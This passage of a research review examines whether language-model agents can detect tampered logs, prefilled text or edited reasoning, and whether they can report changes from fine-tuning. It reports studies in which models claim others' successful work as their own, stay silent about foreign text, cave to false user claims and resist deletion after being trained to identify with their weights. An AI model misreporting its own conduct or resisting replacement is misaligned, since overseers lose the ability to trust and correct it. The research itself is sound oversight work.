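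A supervisor could try to avoid the difficulty with rates by asking about disputes one at a time and averaging the answers, but the forecasts may still be poor. When Blandfort and Pawar showed models the exact items, they asked about each item separately and averaged up to 20 predictions for each condition, and the models reached a correlation of 0.24. In an experiment on a smaller set of evaluations, training Llama to predict its single responses raised its correlation on this task only from 0.45 to 0.50. Running the refund agent on the same 20 disputes would take more computation, but it would measure the agent's behavior directly.

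## Noticing altered or swapped output

Besides asking an agent to predict what it would do, a supervisor can show it a log and ask whether the agent wrote it. An agent that reliably recognized its own work could reject a forged or edited log before using it to judge whether its behavior had changed. But without memory of earlier sessions, the agent has to decide from the text alone. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a collection of tests of language models' cognitive abilities, calls this "amnesic" authorship attribution.

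Its test has two parts. In the first, the model gets two continuations of the same passage, one by a human and one by itself, and must pick its own. In the second, it gets two new texts and must match each to one of the earlier writers. Any careful reader could do the second part by comparing styles, but the first requires some knowledge of the model's own writing, or at least of AI writing.

### Recognizing one's own writing

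The earliest results were fairly positive. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) describes two findings from 2024. Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 could reliably tell its own text from human text, and Laine and colleagues found that several models were above chance at picking their own text over a human's. But that same year, Davidson and colleagues found that models mostly claimed whichever answer they thought was best.

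*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, could recognize their own stories, technical explanations and opinion essays. Each model had written a tenth of the texts and had to say whether it was the author of each one. Always answering "no" would be right 90% of the time, and no model did clearly better than that. Accuracy averaged 82% on texts of about 100 words and 72% on texts of about 500 words, although longer texts contain more clues to style.

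Most models rarely said they had written a text, even when they had. GPT-5, DeepSeek, Qwen and Grok almost never did, while GLM claimed nearly half of the texts it was shown. These differences partly reflect how willing each model was to say yes. In one case, GPT-5 reasoned that it should answer "no" because claiming authorship without certainty would be a bad idea. That policy is sensible, but it makes the answers uninformative about whether a model can recognize its own text.

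In a second task, the models could not answer no and had to name each text's author from a list of all ten. Their overall accuracy was between 10% and 11%, and guessing would give 10%. At least 94% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, though these had written only 40% of the texts. GPT-4.1 always named itself, which would have looked like perfect self-recognition if the test had included only its own writing.

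St. Amand and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement between studies to differences in how the question was posed. They tested up to 21 models and varied whether a model judged one text or chose between two, and whether the texts appeared in the user's message or in the model's own turn. Models recognized their own writing more accurately when they chose between two texts and when the texts were in the user's message. They also tended to claim the better text as their own. A model nearly always recognized its own work when the other text came from a much weaker model, but did worse than chance when the other text came from a stronger one.

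Quality only partly explains how well models recognize their own text. St. Amand and colleagues estimated how well each model would do against a rival that people rated equally highly. When the models chose between two texts in the user's message, 21 of 23 configurations scored above chance, 17 of them reliably. But every model scored within five percentage points of chance when it judged a single text in its own turn. A refund agent reading its own log is in much the same position as a model judging a single text.

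Some models' activations may contain information about authorship that their answers don't reflect. In Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), *Cognitive Surgery*, three models with about 8 billion parameters judged whether they had written a single text, with average accuracies of 39% to 49%, but their activations differed between their own texts and others'. When the researchers used those differences to identify the author and edited the activations to match, accuracy rose to between 66% and 88%. This is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because the activations also distinguished human writing from ChatGPT's, and any model that reads a text will represent something about its style.

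When a model recognizes its own writing, it may also be recognizing a persona. G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct whether it had written various one-sentence news summaries. The model gave a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 for its own summaries and almost zero for human ones. It was about as confident that it had written summaries by its base version, which had not been trained to be an assistant, but gave only 0.05 for summaries it had written itself under an instruction to be a pirate. It was most likely to claim each persona's summaries when it judged them in that same persona. If the shop rewrote its refund agent's persona, the agent might therefore deny writing its genuine logs, even though its weights had not changed.

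### Text inserted into the model's own turn

A prefill is text that software places in a model's turn so that it looks like the model's earlier output. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models notice prefills. An unusual answer is a sign of tampering only if the model has a settled answer to the question, so they started with 1,527 everyday choices, such as indie games or blockbuster games, and asked each in seven wordings. They kept only the questions on which the model chose the same option every time, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5. They avoided political and ethical topics because a model may reject a harmful statement without realizing that someone else wrote it.

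The inserted text argued for the option that the model does not normally choose. It went in one of three places:

- In the model's reasoning, the researchers inserted a few sentences that leaned toward the other option and broke off mid-sentence.
- At the start of its answer, they inserted about 25 words, which also broke off.
- In an earlier turn, they inserted a complete answer, after which the user asked for a final choice.

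The model continued from there. The researchers then asked it whether someone had inserted part of its earlier content, and it had to answer without reasoning first.

| Place of insertion | Opus 4.5 reported it | Reported it when the insertion imitated Opus's style | Returned to its usual answer without reporting it | Cue it cited most often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 6% | 25% | Unusual structure (97% of detections) |
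| Start of answer | 35% | 0% | 12% | Voice unlike its own (77%) |
| Earlier turn | 9% | 0% | 28% | Voice unlike its own (69%) |

Opus raised no false alarms on untouched conversations, and its balanced accuracy was 55% to 68%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported more of the insertions, including 89% of those in its reasoning, and had false alarm rates of up to 4%. Four of the eight models tested, including DeepSeek V3 and Gemma 3 27B, reported almost none of the insertions.

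Opus wrote the insertions for the first column of results in separate sessions, after the researchers told it to argue for the other option. Its reports therefore show that it can sometimes recognize a passage it would not have written in the current conversation, but not that it can tell who wrote the passage. Recognizing such passages is more relevant to a supervisor who wants to know about consistency.

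The wording of the question made a large difference. With the strongest prompting, Opus detected 95% of the insertions in its reasoning. Letting it think before answering raised its balanced accuracy there to 96%. That accuracy implies a false alarm rate of at most 8%, so Opus had not simply become more willing to report tampering. For earlier turns, its balanced accuracy rose from near chance to about 70%. Opus was less accurate in all three places when the question did not mention tampering.

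### Returning to the usual answer in silence

Opus often went back to its usual preference without reporting that any earlier text was foreign. In one case, an inserted earlier turn stated a preference for a manicured lawn over a wildflower garden. When the user asked for a final choice, Opus picked the wildflower garden and treated the switch as a change of mind, explaining that its first answer had leaned toward what people conventionally value. It then reported that all of its earlier content was genuine, although it had never given that first answer.

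When the insertion came at the start of the answer, Opus reported it but still argued for the inserted option in 28% of trials. Across all models and settings, the correlation between detecting insertions and resisting them was only 0.08. Whether the insertion contradicted the model's preference strongly affected whether the model went along with it, but affected reporting less in the Claude models.

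Wang and colleagues found the same gap between resisting and detecting insertions on questions about ethics and an AI's own conduct. Opus resisted 87% of the insertions in its reasoning on these questions, compared with 49% on everyday ones, but its balanced accuracy at detecting them was only 53%, compared with 67%. When it objected openly, it usually blamed a leading question or treated the inserted text as its own mistake. Similarly, a refund agent might correct a forged decision in its log and apologize for making it.

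### Cues that look like self-recognition

The Claude models relied heavily on style to detect insertions. When another model reworded an insertion without changing its argument, the odds of reporting it rose almost fivefold for Opus and about 23-fold for Claude Haiku 4.5. Giving the writer of the insertions five examples of Opus's real answers nearly eliminated detection, as the table shows. Some models missed even obvious changes of style. Gemma 3 27B reported only 1% of insertions rewritten in capital letters with many exclamation points, but 96% of those rewritten in a cute internet dialect.

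Opus's explanations suggest that it also relied on other cues, but these explanations may be wrong. Wang and colleagues could not insert text into its hidden reasoning, so they put the reasoning in its visible reply, after a tag that marks the start of a thought. In 97% of the cases where Opus detected altered reasoning, it cited a structural oddity such as this tag. However, the untouched replies that Wang and colleagues print for comparison contain the same tag, and Opus did not normally report those as altered. Like Nisbett and Wilson's subjects, it may have picked a plausible reason after reaching its verdict.

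Transcripts of agents at work contain still more cues. Wang and colleagues showed each model transcripts of software repairs, some by that model and some by others. Gemini models and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim successful repairs as their own than failed ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed a repair that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had made, and added, "I remember the whole thinking process." An agent with this bias could disown bad past decisions and claim good ones, whether or not it had made them.

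The testing software also added tags to messages from GPT-5.2. The models could see these tags, but people viewing the transcripts could not. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited the tags as evidence that it had not written the messages. Removing the tags shifted its answers on chat transcripts by 24 percentage points. Someone who did not know about them could have mistaken the model's reaction to a formatting error for self-recognition.

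No model was good at judging every kind of transcript. Opus 4.5 was the most accurate on software repairs but near chance on chats, while GPT-5.2 did well on chats and poorly on repairs. Opus 4.6's balanced accuracy on repairs ranged from 53% to 86% depending on the wording of the question. Opus 4.5 correctly said that 88% of the transcripts of agents misbehaving were not its own, but the researchers had no examples of its own misbehavior for comparison, and it might have said the same about those.

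In a final experiment, 14 models looked for a replaced assistant turn in 198 conversations from public datasets. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, distinguished replaced turns from original ones with an AUROC of 0.80. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini scored below 0.4, so they found the replacements less suspicious than the originals. The models had not written the original turns either and had to look for the turn that didn't fit, so a high score shows careful reading but not self-recognition.

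Models also rarely mentioned replaced turns unless asked. When told simply to continue the conversation, every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of cases. In one conversation about Holocaust denial, the researchers replaced a reply with a passage about a programming tool. Claude Sonnet 4 put the chance of tampering at 100% when asked, but ignored the passage when told to continue.

### Edited chains of thought

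Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) edited half of the chains of thought that four open models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, wrote for science, general knowledge and mathematics questions. To edit a chain, they inserted an irrelevant step, deleted the second half, paraphrased the text or substituted another model's reasoning on the same question.

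When warned that someone might have changed their reasoning, the models were usually only slightly better than chance at telling whether it had happened. They often could not reliably detect even that half of the reasoning was missing. Without a warning, they did no better than chance. In earlier informal tests described by Napa and colleagues, Cywiński and colleagues also found that models rarely flagged such edits, though they noticed more of the edits that contradicted the models' instructions or affected a decision.

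Napa and colleagues then gave each model edited and unedited reasoning by other models. A model that could recognize its own way of reasoning should have spotted edits to it more easily than edits to other models' reasoning, but none reliably did. GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher when judging other models' reasoning. The main comparison used only 200 questions, so it could easily have missed a difference of less than about ten percentage points.

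In another test, the researchers changed one step, told the models how it had changed, and asked which step it was. The models identified an irrelevant inserted step between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time, but a paraphrased or missing step only a few percent of the time. They could evidently detect a step that made no sense, but could barely predict what they would have written instead.

These results look much worse than Opus's 95%, but the experiments differed. Napa and colleagues could not test the leading commercial models because their hidden reasoning cannot be changed. Opus was also judging text about a settled preference, and the inserted argument usually went against that preference. A chain of thought about a chemistry problem can reach the same answer in many ways, so an unfamiliar step is less suspicious.

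### Recognition without a report

A model can also react to its own text without being asked about it. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how certain models were about the next token while they read various texts. Their measure was entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of token *i*. Entropy is zero when the model is sure of the next token and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. Five chat models each read answers to the same 20 prompts, written by themselves and by the other four. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on anyone else's.

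This difference was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. It was also missing from the base version of Llama-3.1-70B, so it depends on the training that turns a model into an assistant. The refund agent might therefore continue a genuine log with more certainty than a forged one. An engineer with access to the agent's probabilities could measure this as entropy, but entropy is not a self-report, and the agent might still answer the supervisor's question wrongly.

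G. and Lindsey tested reports separately, using Llama-3.1-70B. They asked the model to "think of a food" and explain why it was interesting, but inserted "Haggis is" at the start of its answer. The model usually reported this insertion correctly. They then replaced the model's stored processing of the request with its processing of a request to describe haggis. The inserted opening now matched the stored request, and in four of the five subject areas tested, the probability of reporting an insertion fell from at least 0.56 to below 0.01.

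The swap also worked in the other direction. When the model had freely chosen another food, replacing its processing of the request could make it report that someone had inserted its answer. This worked even when the researchers made the replacement after the answer was complete, just before the model gave its verdict. So the model seems to compare its answer with what the request led it to intend, and to do so only when asked. This fits the experiment on recalled intentions in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*.

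Further tests indicated that these reports do not depend on the internal surprise signal that affects entropy. A model may therefore react to foreign text without being able to report it, much as Opus returned to its usual answer without comment. The experiment used only eight pairs of simple prompts and one older model. The comparison also requires the model's processing of the original request, which the refund agent no longer has when it checks a log from last month.

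### Choice blindness

People often fail to notice when someone swaps their choices. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes experiments in which Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people to choose between two faces, then secretly swapped the chosen face for the other. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. When they missed one, they often gave detailed and confident reasons for a choice they had not made. The researchers called this choice blindness. Later work also found it in moral and political attitudes, though people noticed between a third and a half of those swaps.

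Wu repeated the experiment with text. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers and picked the better answer in each pair. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one," and asked them to justify their choice. They detected 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the swapped answer as specific and accurate, though it wrongly called Lucifer a planet.

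Some people who did not report a swap still wrote reasons that fit their original answer better than the one on the screen. Nine people who never objected during the task described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterward. Like Opus, people could be influenced by a mismatch without reporting it.

Wu then gave 15 language models a similar test. Each model chose between two answers and explained why. The user replied, "Great, so you preferred Response A," when the model had chosen B, and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4.1% to 33.0%. Most models did far better than people, but their task was much easier because their choices and reasons were still in the conversation, while the people could no longer see which answer they had picked. Anyone else who read the model's previous message could have corrected the user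 just as easily.

In another version, the models gave only the letter of their choice, without reasons. Acceptance of false claims rose significantly in four of the 15 models, and in DeepSeek-R1 it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still caught nearly every false claim. Wu concludes that some models rely on shallow matching with their earlier text. But the letter was still visible, so DeepSeek-R1 could have checked it and corrected the user.

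The model may have noticed the false claim and gone along with the user anyway. When the user in Wu's study stated the model's choice correctly but urged it to reconsider, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time. Models were also more likely to accept a false claim when their original preference was weak. The refund agent may therefore agree with a supervisor who tells it, "You escalated this one," even when the log it can see records a refund.

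In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025), models chose between two latitudes for a city and then answered again, usually after seeing advice presented as coming from another model. In some trials, they could see their first answer, and in others the researchers had replaced it with "xx". Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. It never changed its answer when the first one was visible and it received no advice. Some of a model's apparent consistency within a conversation therefore comes from seeing its earlier answers.

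The researchers also replaced the model's answer with a wrong one. The question was which of two numbers was even, and the model abandoned the false answer about three quarters of the time. It could do this by solving the problem again, without recognizing that the answer was not its own. Neither study asked models to detect a swap when their earlier choice was hidden, but the obvious method would again be to re-solve the problem.

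Simple arithmetic shows how well that method could work. Suppose the refund agent has two options in a certain kind of dispute, and its probability of choosing a refund is *p*, the same as last month. It checks a log entry by deciding the case again and objects if its new decision differs from the logged one.

| Log entry | Probability that the agent objects | If *p* = 0.95 | If *p* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
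| Swapped | *p*² + (1 − *p*)² | 0.905 | 0.52 |
| Genuine | 2*p*(1 − *p*) | 0.095 | 0.48 |

The agent catches most swaps and raises few false alarms when its habit is strong, but does little better than guessing when the habit is weak, which is why Wang and colleagues kept only settled preferences. The method also works only if the habit has not changed. If an update made the agent escalate every dispute that it used to refund, it would object to every genuine entry and accept every swapped one. A supervisor who knew that the log was genuine could take those objections as a sign of change, but could find the same change by rerunning the old disputes.

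## Reporting changes made by training

Training can change an agent's behavior without leaving any trace in the text the agent reads. Researchers can study this by fine-tuning a model, measuring its behavior before and after, and asking it to describe its behavior without showing it any examples. The model has no log to consult, and if it relied on general knowledge about AI assistants, it would give the same answer before and after fine-tuning. If the answer changes along with the behavior, the information must have come through the weights. Someone who read only the question would not have that information, so these experiments are the strongest evidence that models can monitor their own behavior.

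In *Tell Me About Yourself* (January 2025), Betley and colleagues found that models could describe a behavior they had learned from fine-tuning. The training examples showed the behavior, such as making high-risk decisions or writing insecure code, but never labeled it. These models had no training in self-description, whereas other researchers have trained models on records of the models' own answers.

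### Making models harmful and safe again

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, changed their models' behavior twice, in opposite directions. They used emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of flawed examples makes a model broadly harmful. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 in three sizes (full, mini and nano) on either 800 trivia questions with wrong answers or 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. They then realigned each model by training it on the same kind of material with correct answers or secure code. With the three originals, this gave 15 models.

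To measure harmfulness, they gave each model 320 prompts meant to provoke insults, stereotypes or dangerous advice. Each model answered every prompt ten times, the original GPT-4.1 scored the answers, and only the most harmful of the ten counted. The models also assessed themselves on six pairs of traits, such as harmless or harmful and honest or dishonest. The researchers asked about each pair in four ways and averaged the results:

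- The model chose one of the two words.
- It placed itself on a scale from 0 to 10.
- It rated from 1 to 5 how well a statement such as "I am honest rather than dishonest" described it.
- It read a rule that, for example, harmless agents answer in French and harmful ones in German, then answered an unrelated question. Its choice of language served as the self-rating.

The table shows measured harmfulness and the self-ratings for "harmless or harmful", both on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1. Each cell gives the scores of the original, harmful and realigned versions in that order.

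| Model and training material | Measured harmfulness | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Full, trivia | 0.07 → 0.80 → 0.18 | 0.00 → 0.64 → 0.00 |
| Mini, trivia | 0.08 → 0.60 → 0.52 | 0.00 → 0.59 → 0.26 |
| Nano, trivia | 0.07 → 0.73 → 0.60 | 0.06 → 0.63 → 0.17 |
| Full, code | 0.07 → 0.41 → 0.17 | 0.00 → 0.59 → 0.08 |
| Mini, code | 0.08 → 0.56 → 0.32 | 0.00 → 0.24 → 0.31 |
| Nano, code | 0.07 → 0.21 → 0.23 | 0.06 → 0.27 → 0.31 |

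All six harmful versions rated themselves as more harmful than their originals rated themselves. Across the 15 models, the rank correlation between measured and self-rated harmfulness was 0.79. Nothing in the prompts distinguished one version from another, so the differences in self-ratings must come from the weights.

Much of that correlation comes from the three harmless original models and the three very harmful models trained on wrong trivia. Among the other nine models, the rank correlation calculated from the published averages is only about 0.2. Nine models is a small sample, and leaving out the extremes lowers almost any correlation. Still, the self-ratings seem to distinguish very harmful models from harmless ones much better than they rank the models in between.

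### When the self-description recovers first

Realignment worked well on the full-size models. In the two smaller models trained on trivia, it corrected the self-descriptions much more than the behavior. The nano model's measured harmfulness fell from 0.73 to 0.60, undoing about a fifth of the original increase, while its self-rated harmfulness fell from 0.63 to 0.17, undoing about four fifths. In hypothetical scenarios, it chose to accept harm rather than avoid it about 3% of the time, down from 82%. A supervisor who relied on these self-reports would have concluded that realignment had largely succeeded.

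The mini model trained on code erred in the opposite direction. Realignment reduced its measured harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.32, but it rated itself slightly more harmful than before.

The models could have produced the trivia results without monitoring themselves. The first round of training taught them to answer short questions wrongly. For a well-behaved assistant, "evil" is the wrong answer to "Are you good or evil?", so a model with a habit of answering wrongly might choose it regardless of how it treats users. Training on correct answers would then break the habit and restore the favorable self-description, even if the model still gave dangerous advice. This account fits the two smaller models, but it doesn't explain why the full-size model trained on insecure code also rated itself as harmful. Asking the models to rate another AI system too would help distinguish a changed view of themselves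 from a general tendency to give bad answers.

Part of the gap may also come from how Vaugrante and colleagues measured harm. They kept only the worst of ten responses, so a model that gave nine safe answers and one dangerous one would get a high harm score, while its self-rating might describe its typical answer.

The question format also affected the results. Models trained on wrong trivia described themselves as most harmful when choosing between two words and least harmful when giving a number from 0 to 10. A supervisor who changed the format between two checks could therefore mistake the effect of the new format for a change in the agent.

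### Describing the present and reporting a change

Each of these models described itself as it was at the time, and the researchers compared the descriptions. None of the models reported a change. A supervisor can make the same comparison only by asking the questions before an update, saving the answers, and asking again in the same way afterward.

Without saved answers, the supervisor would have to ask the updated agent how its behavior has changed, and the agent would need information about the old version to answer. The agent might compare its present tendencies with what it knows about AI assistants in general. A model inclined to insult people could guess that training had made it worse, because most assistants don't insult people. But an agent whose refund rate had risen from 40% to 60% could not infer the change this way, since either rate would be normal for some shop.

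In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) asked models directly about changes in their safety. They collected 213 fine-tuned versions of two open models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B, from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Developers had trained these versions for many purposes, including answering medical questions, talking like a pirate and use in safety research.

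The researchers gave the fine-tuned models and their originals 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as fraud and cyberattacks. A judge model scored each response from 1 to 5 for how fully it complied. The difference between a version's average score and the original's determined the correct label for each category: substantially safer, slightly safer, largely unchanged, slightly riskier or substantially riskier. In many categories, fine-tuning made models riskier on average, but the versions differed from one another by more than this average shift, so a shop could not tell from the general trend how its own agent had changed.

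The models then answered questions such as "What changed in your safety posture for fraud and social engineering?" The main test used 12 Qwen and nine Gemma versions. When answers were scored only on the direction of change (safer, unchanged or riskier), the Qwen models were right 12.9% of the time and the Gemma models 29.4%, both below the 33.3% expected from random guessing.

"Largely unchanged" was almost certainly the correct label in 65% of the Qwen cases and 54% of the Gemma cases, because always giving the most common label scored the same with three labels as with five. An agent that assumed it never changed would therefore have done well. With five labels, the Qwen models were right in only 3.6% of all cases, so they correctly answered "largely unchanged" in at most one in 18 of the cases where it applied. The Gemma models were right in 16.7% of all cases, so they did so in fewer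 than one in three.

The remaining errors on unchanged cases were either false reports of change or answers that the scoring software could not classify. The software accepted an answer only if it contained exactly one of five set phrases, which do not appear in the published questions. It would have marked "I'm about as careful as before" wrong. The low scores may therefore partly reflect the required format. A random guesser's answers would always be in that format, so the scores do not show that the models knew less than a random guesser.

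Some of the correct labels are also uncertain. A shift of 0.08 points was enough to count as a change, and one category had only 25 prompts. If a single response in that category moved from a score of 1 to 3, the average would rise by 0.08 and the label would become "slightly riskier". Two runs of the same model could easily differ by that much.

A second task did not depend on set phrases. Each model wrote a report on how its behavior in one category differed from the original model's. A judge compared this report with ten reference reports, which another model had written after reading both versions' responses. The fine-tuned models did poorly here too, scoring far below the same models with special training, so the first task's format is unlikely to be the whole problem.

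### Introspection adapters

The special training uses an introspection adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes a fine-tuned model describe what its fine-tuning changed. If θ₀ stands for the weights of the original model and τᵢ for the changes made by a particular round of fine-tuning, that version has the weights

θᵢ = θ₀ + τᵢ

The researchers attach the adapter to many versions, ask each how its behavior has changed, and adjust the adapter until the answers match the measured changes. They then attach it to versions it was not trained on. If it still produces correct answers, it has learned a general way of turning differences in weights into descriptions.

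Earlier, Goel et al. and Shenoy et al. chose which behavior to implant in each model, so they knew what the model should report. Yoshida et al. wanted to detect side effects that nobody had planned. In their example, which is similar to the refund agent, a developer fine-tunes a customer support model on ordinary dialogues and wonders whether it has become less likely to refuse harmful requests.

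They also changed the design. With a standard adapter, a layer of the model computes

*h* = *W*₀*x* + Δ*h*ᵢ + *BAx*

where *x* is the input to the layer, *W*₀*x* is the output of the original weights, Δ*h*ᵢ is the contribution of the fine-tuning and *BAx* is the contribution of the adapter. The adapter works only from *x*, so it cannot directly process what the fine-tuning contributed in that layer. The new "delta-aware" adapter receives *W*₀*x* and Δ*h*ᵢ as two separate inputs. This is possible only if the fine-tuning is stored separately from the original weights, as it was for all 213 models.

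For comparison, the researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the correct label from the model's activations as it reads the question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with three labels.

| Test cases | Original model | Always "unchanged" | Asked directly | Probe | Standard adapter | Delta-aware adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New versions, familiar categories | Qwen | 64.6 | 12.9 | 66.4 | 71.6 | 72.6 |
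| | Gemma | 53.7 | 29.4 | 50.9 | 52.7 | 60.6 |
| Familiar versions, new categories | Qwen | 43.7 | 26.7 | 64.8 | 62.1 | 66.9 |
| | Gemma | 45.0 | 23.2 | 64.7 | 60.9 | 61.2 |
| New versions, new categories | Qwen | 48.4 | 22.3 | 45.0 | 47.0 | 56.3 |
| | Gemma | 51.0 | 31.8 | 47.1 | 43.6 | 51.9 |

Adapters did far better than direct questions, but some of that improvement comes from learning to use the set phrases. Always answering "unchanged" is a stronger baseline. On new versions in familiar categories, the delta-aware adapter beat that baseline by seven or eight points. When the categories were also new, its advantage on Gemma shrank to 0.9 points.

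Accuracy also doesn't show how the adapter got that result. Macro-F1, which weights each label equally, penalizes a method that detects stability but misses changes. In the hardest Gemma test, the delta-aware adapter's macro-F1 was 26.3, below the 31.3 expected from random guessing, so it was evidently answering "unchanged" most of the time.

The probes did nearly as well as the adapters. Averaged over both models and all the accuracy and F1 scores, the delta-aware adapter scored 3.6 points higher than the probe on new versions in familiar categories and 4.5 points higher when both version and category were new, but 1.8 points lower on familiar versions in new categories. A classifier that generates no text can therefore extract much of the same information from the activations, so the correct labels alone do not show that the model has any special ability to examine itself. Yoshida and colleagues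 accept that the classification scores establish no clear practical advantage for adapters.

Unlike a probe, an adapter can describe a change in ordinary language. For example, it might report that a model still refuses to write malware but now discusses ways to evade a firewall. Adapters substantially raised the scores for written reports in every test, and the delta-aware adapter did better than the standard one. However, the adapters were trained on reference reports of the same kind as those used for scoring, so part of the gain may come from learning what such reports usually contain.

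Another experiment supports the idea that the delta-aware adapter uses the effects of the fine-tuning. The researchers took ten pairs of versions whose safety had changed in opposite directions and asked both versions in each pair the same questions. When they replaced the fine-tuning's contribution in one version with the other's, the answer shifted toward the other version's answer. With a standard adapter, the shift was smaller and sometimes went the wrong way. The researchers had selected pairs that always answered correctly, so the experiment helps explain the correct answers but does not show how common they are.

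To use this method, the shop would have to control the model's weights, collect dozens of fine-tuned versions and measure how each had changed. It could not attach an adapter to a model it rents from a commercial provider. If an agent can report changes only with an adapter, the supervisor also learns little about what ordinary agents can report when asked.

### Self-descriptions as part of a persona

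Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that a model's description of itself as misaligned may be just another behavior it learned from training on bad examples. For instance, the training might give the model the persona of a villain who does harm and admits to being evil. The model's self-rating would then match its behavior because both belong to the same persona, even if the model could not observe its own behavior.

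*The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) provides some evidence on the link between models' self-descriptions and their behavior. Hao and Ho trained the descriptions directly, by fine-tuning five open models on 1,200 questions and answers about what the word "I" refers to. One version of each model learned that it is its weights and ends when no copy of them exists. Other versions learned that they are a single running process, a family of models, a goal or a set of preferences. The researchers removed any answer that expressed a wish, an intention or a value judgment, so the examples stated what the model is and not what it should do.

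The descriptions still changed the models' choices. When a maintainer proposed replacing the weights and deleting every copy of the old ones, the models trained to identify with their weights refused 45 percentage points more often than the original models. Models trained on the other descriptions also became 8 to 52 points more protective of whatever they identified with. Resistance to losing anything else fell in 14 of 20 comparisons, so the training did not just make the models more resistant to change in general.

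These results make the persona explanation more plausible, because a model's self-description and its choices shifted together without any sign that it had observed its own behavior. But they don't test the explanation directly, because Hao and Ho trained the description and measured the choices, whereas the GPT-4.1 experiment trained the behavior and measured the description. Hao and Ho also used no harmful self-descriptions, did not test whether self-reports were accurate, and measured choices in hypothetical scenarios rather than actions with real tools.

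The results from the smaller GPT-4.1 models are also hard to explain with a persona. If a single persona produced both the harmful answers and the harmful self-ratings, weakening it should have reduced both, but the self-ratings recovered while much of the harm remained. Han and colleagues' persona instructions likewise changed self-ratings much more than behavior. A shared persona may explain why self-ratings and behavior often change together, but training can evidently change one without the other.

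According to *Can LLMs Introspect?*, good performance alone cannot establish that a model represents its own internal states. Researchers need tests in which self-monitoring and simpler explanations predict different answers. For example, they could train a refund agent to approve more claims when the order number ends in 7, without stating the rule. If the agent then mentioned order numbers when describing its behavior, a generous persona could not explain that answer, though it could explain why the agent called itself generous.

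The explanation affects which changes a supervisor could learn about from an agent's self-description. If the description follows the persona, it may reveal that the agent has become hostile or reckless, but probably not that it has stopped checking orders before paying.

The question "Have you changed?" is also ambiguous under Hao and Ho's definitions. A model trained to identify with its weights learned that new weights make a different individual, while one trained to identify with its family learned that changing one member leaves it the same. After the same update, the two could give opposite answers even if they agreed on every fact about their behavior. A supervisor can avoid this ambiguity by asking about conduct, such as how often the agent pays without a receipt.

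### Which version is answering

An agent that knew its version could at least infer that it had been updated. In December 2026, Variengien (*LLMs don't know who they are*, 2026) asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models, without a system prompt, which model they thought they were. The models named the right family, which fits Bai and colleagues' finding that models generally know their family. But they did not know their tier, such as Haiku or Opus, or their version, such as Opus 5 or Opus 5.5. Variengien describes these as quick experimental results.

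Some models even misidentify the company that developed them. In examples from *Some models don’t identify with their official name*, Kimi K2.5 reasoned that it was Claude, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, when asked in Chinese, called itself ChatGPT and then named DeepSeek as its developer. One likely cause is training on text written by other models, which can transfer those models' identities along with their abilities.

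Models also estimated their own abilities poorly. Claude Fable 5.2 and the less capable Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of their own scores on the Epoch Capability Index, a measure of general ability. Letting models search the web and run code to test themselves barely changed their estimates. Models that revised their estimates did so mostly because they had inferred when their training data ended and assumed they were a model released after that date. Variengien suggests that a model's view of itself may depend more on text about earlier models than on its own behavior. If so, an updated agent asked to describe itself might partly describe an earlier model.

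Chat services usually state the model's name in the system prompt, and the shop could do the same for its refund agent. The agent could then compare that name with the one in last month's notes and correctly report that it had been updated. Anyone else who read both names could report the same thing, and neither they nor the agent could tell from the names whether the agent now handles refunds differently.

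## Evidence from inside the model

Besides changing a model's weights, researchers can alter its activations while it processes a text and ask it whether it notices anything. The text contains no sign of the alteration, so an outsider reading it could only guess whether there was one. If models can detect such alterations, they have some privileged access to their own processing, which an agent might be able to use to monitor itself.

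### Planting a concept

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, devised the main test in 2025 and described it in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He calls the technique concept injection. A model processes text through a series of layers, each of which updates the activations, and the experimenter intervenes at one of them:

1. The experimenter sends the model the request "Tell me about bread" and records the activations at that layer just before the reply begins. Subtracting the average activations for the same request about other words leaves a list of numbers, or vector, that represents bread.
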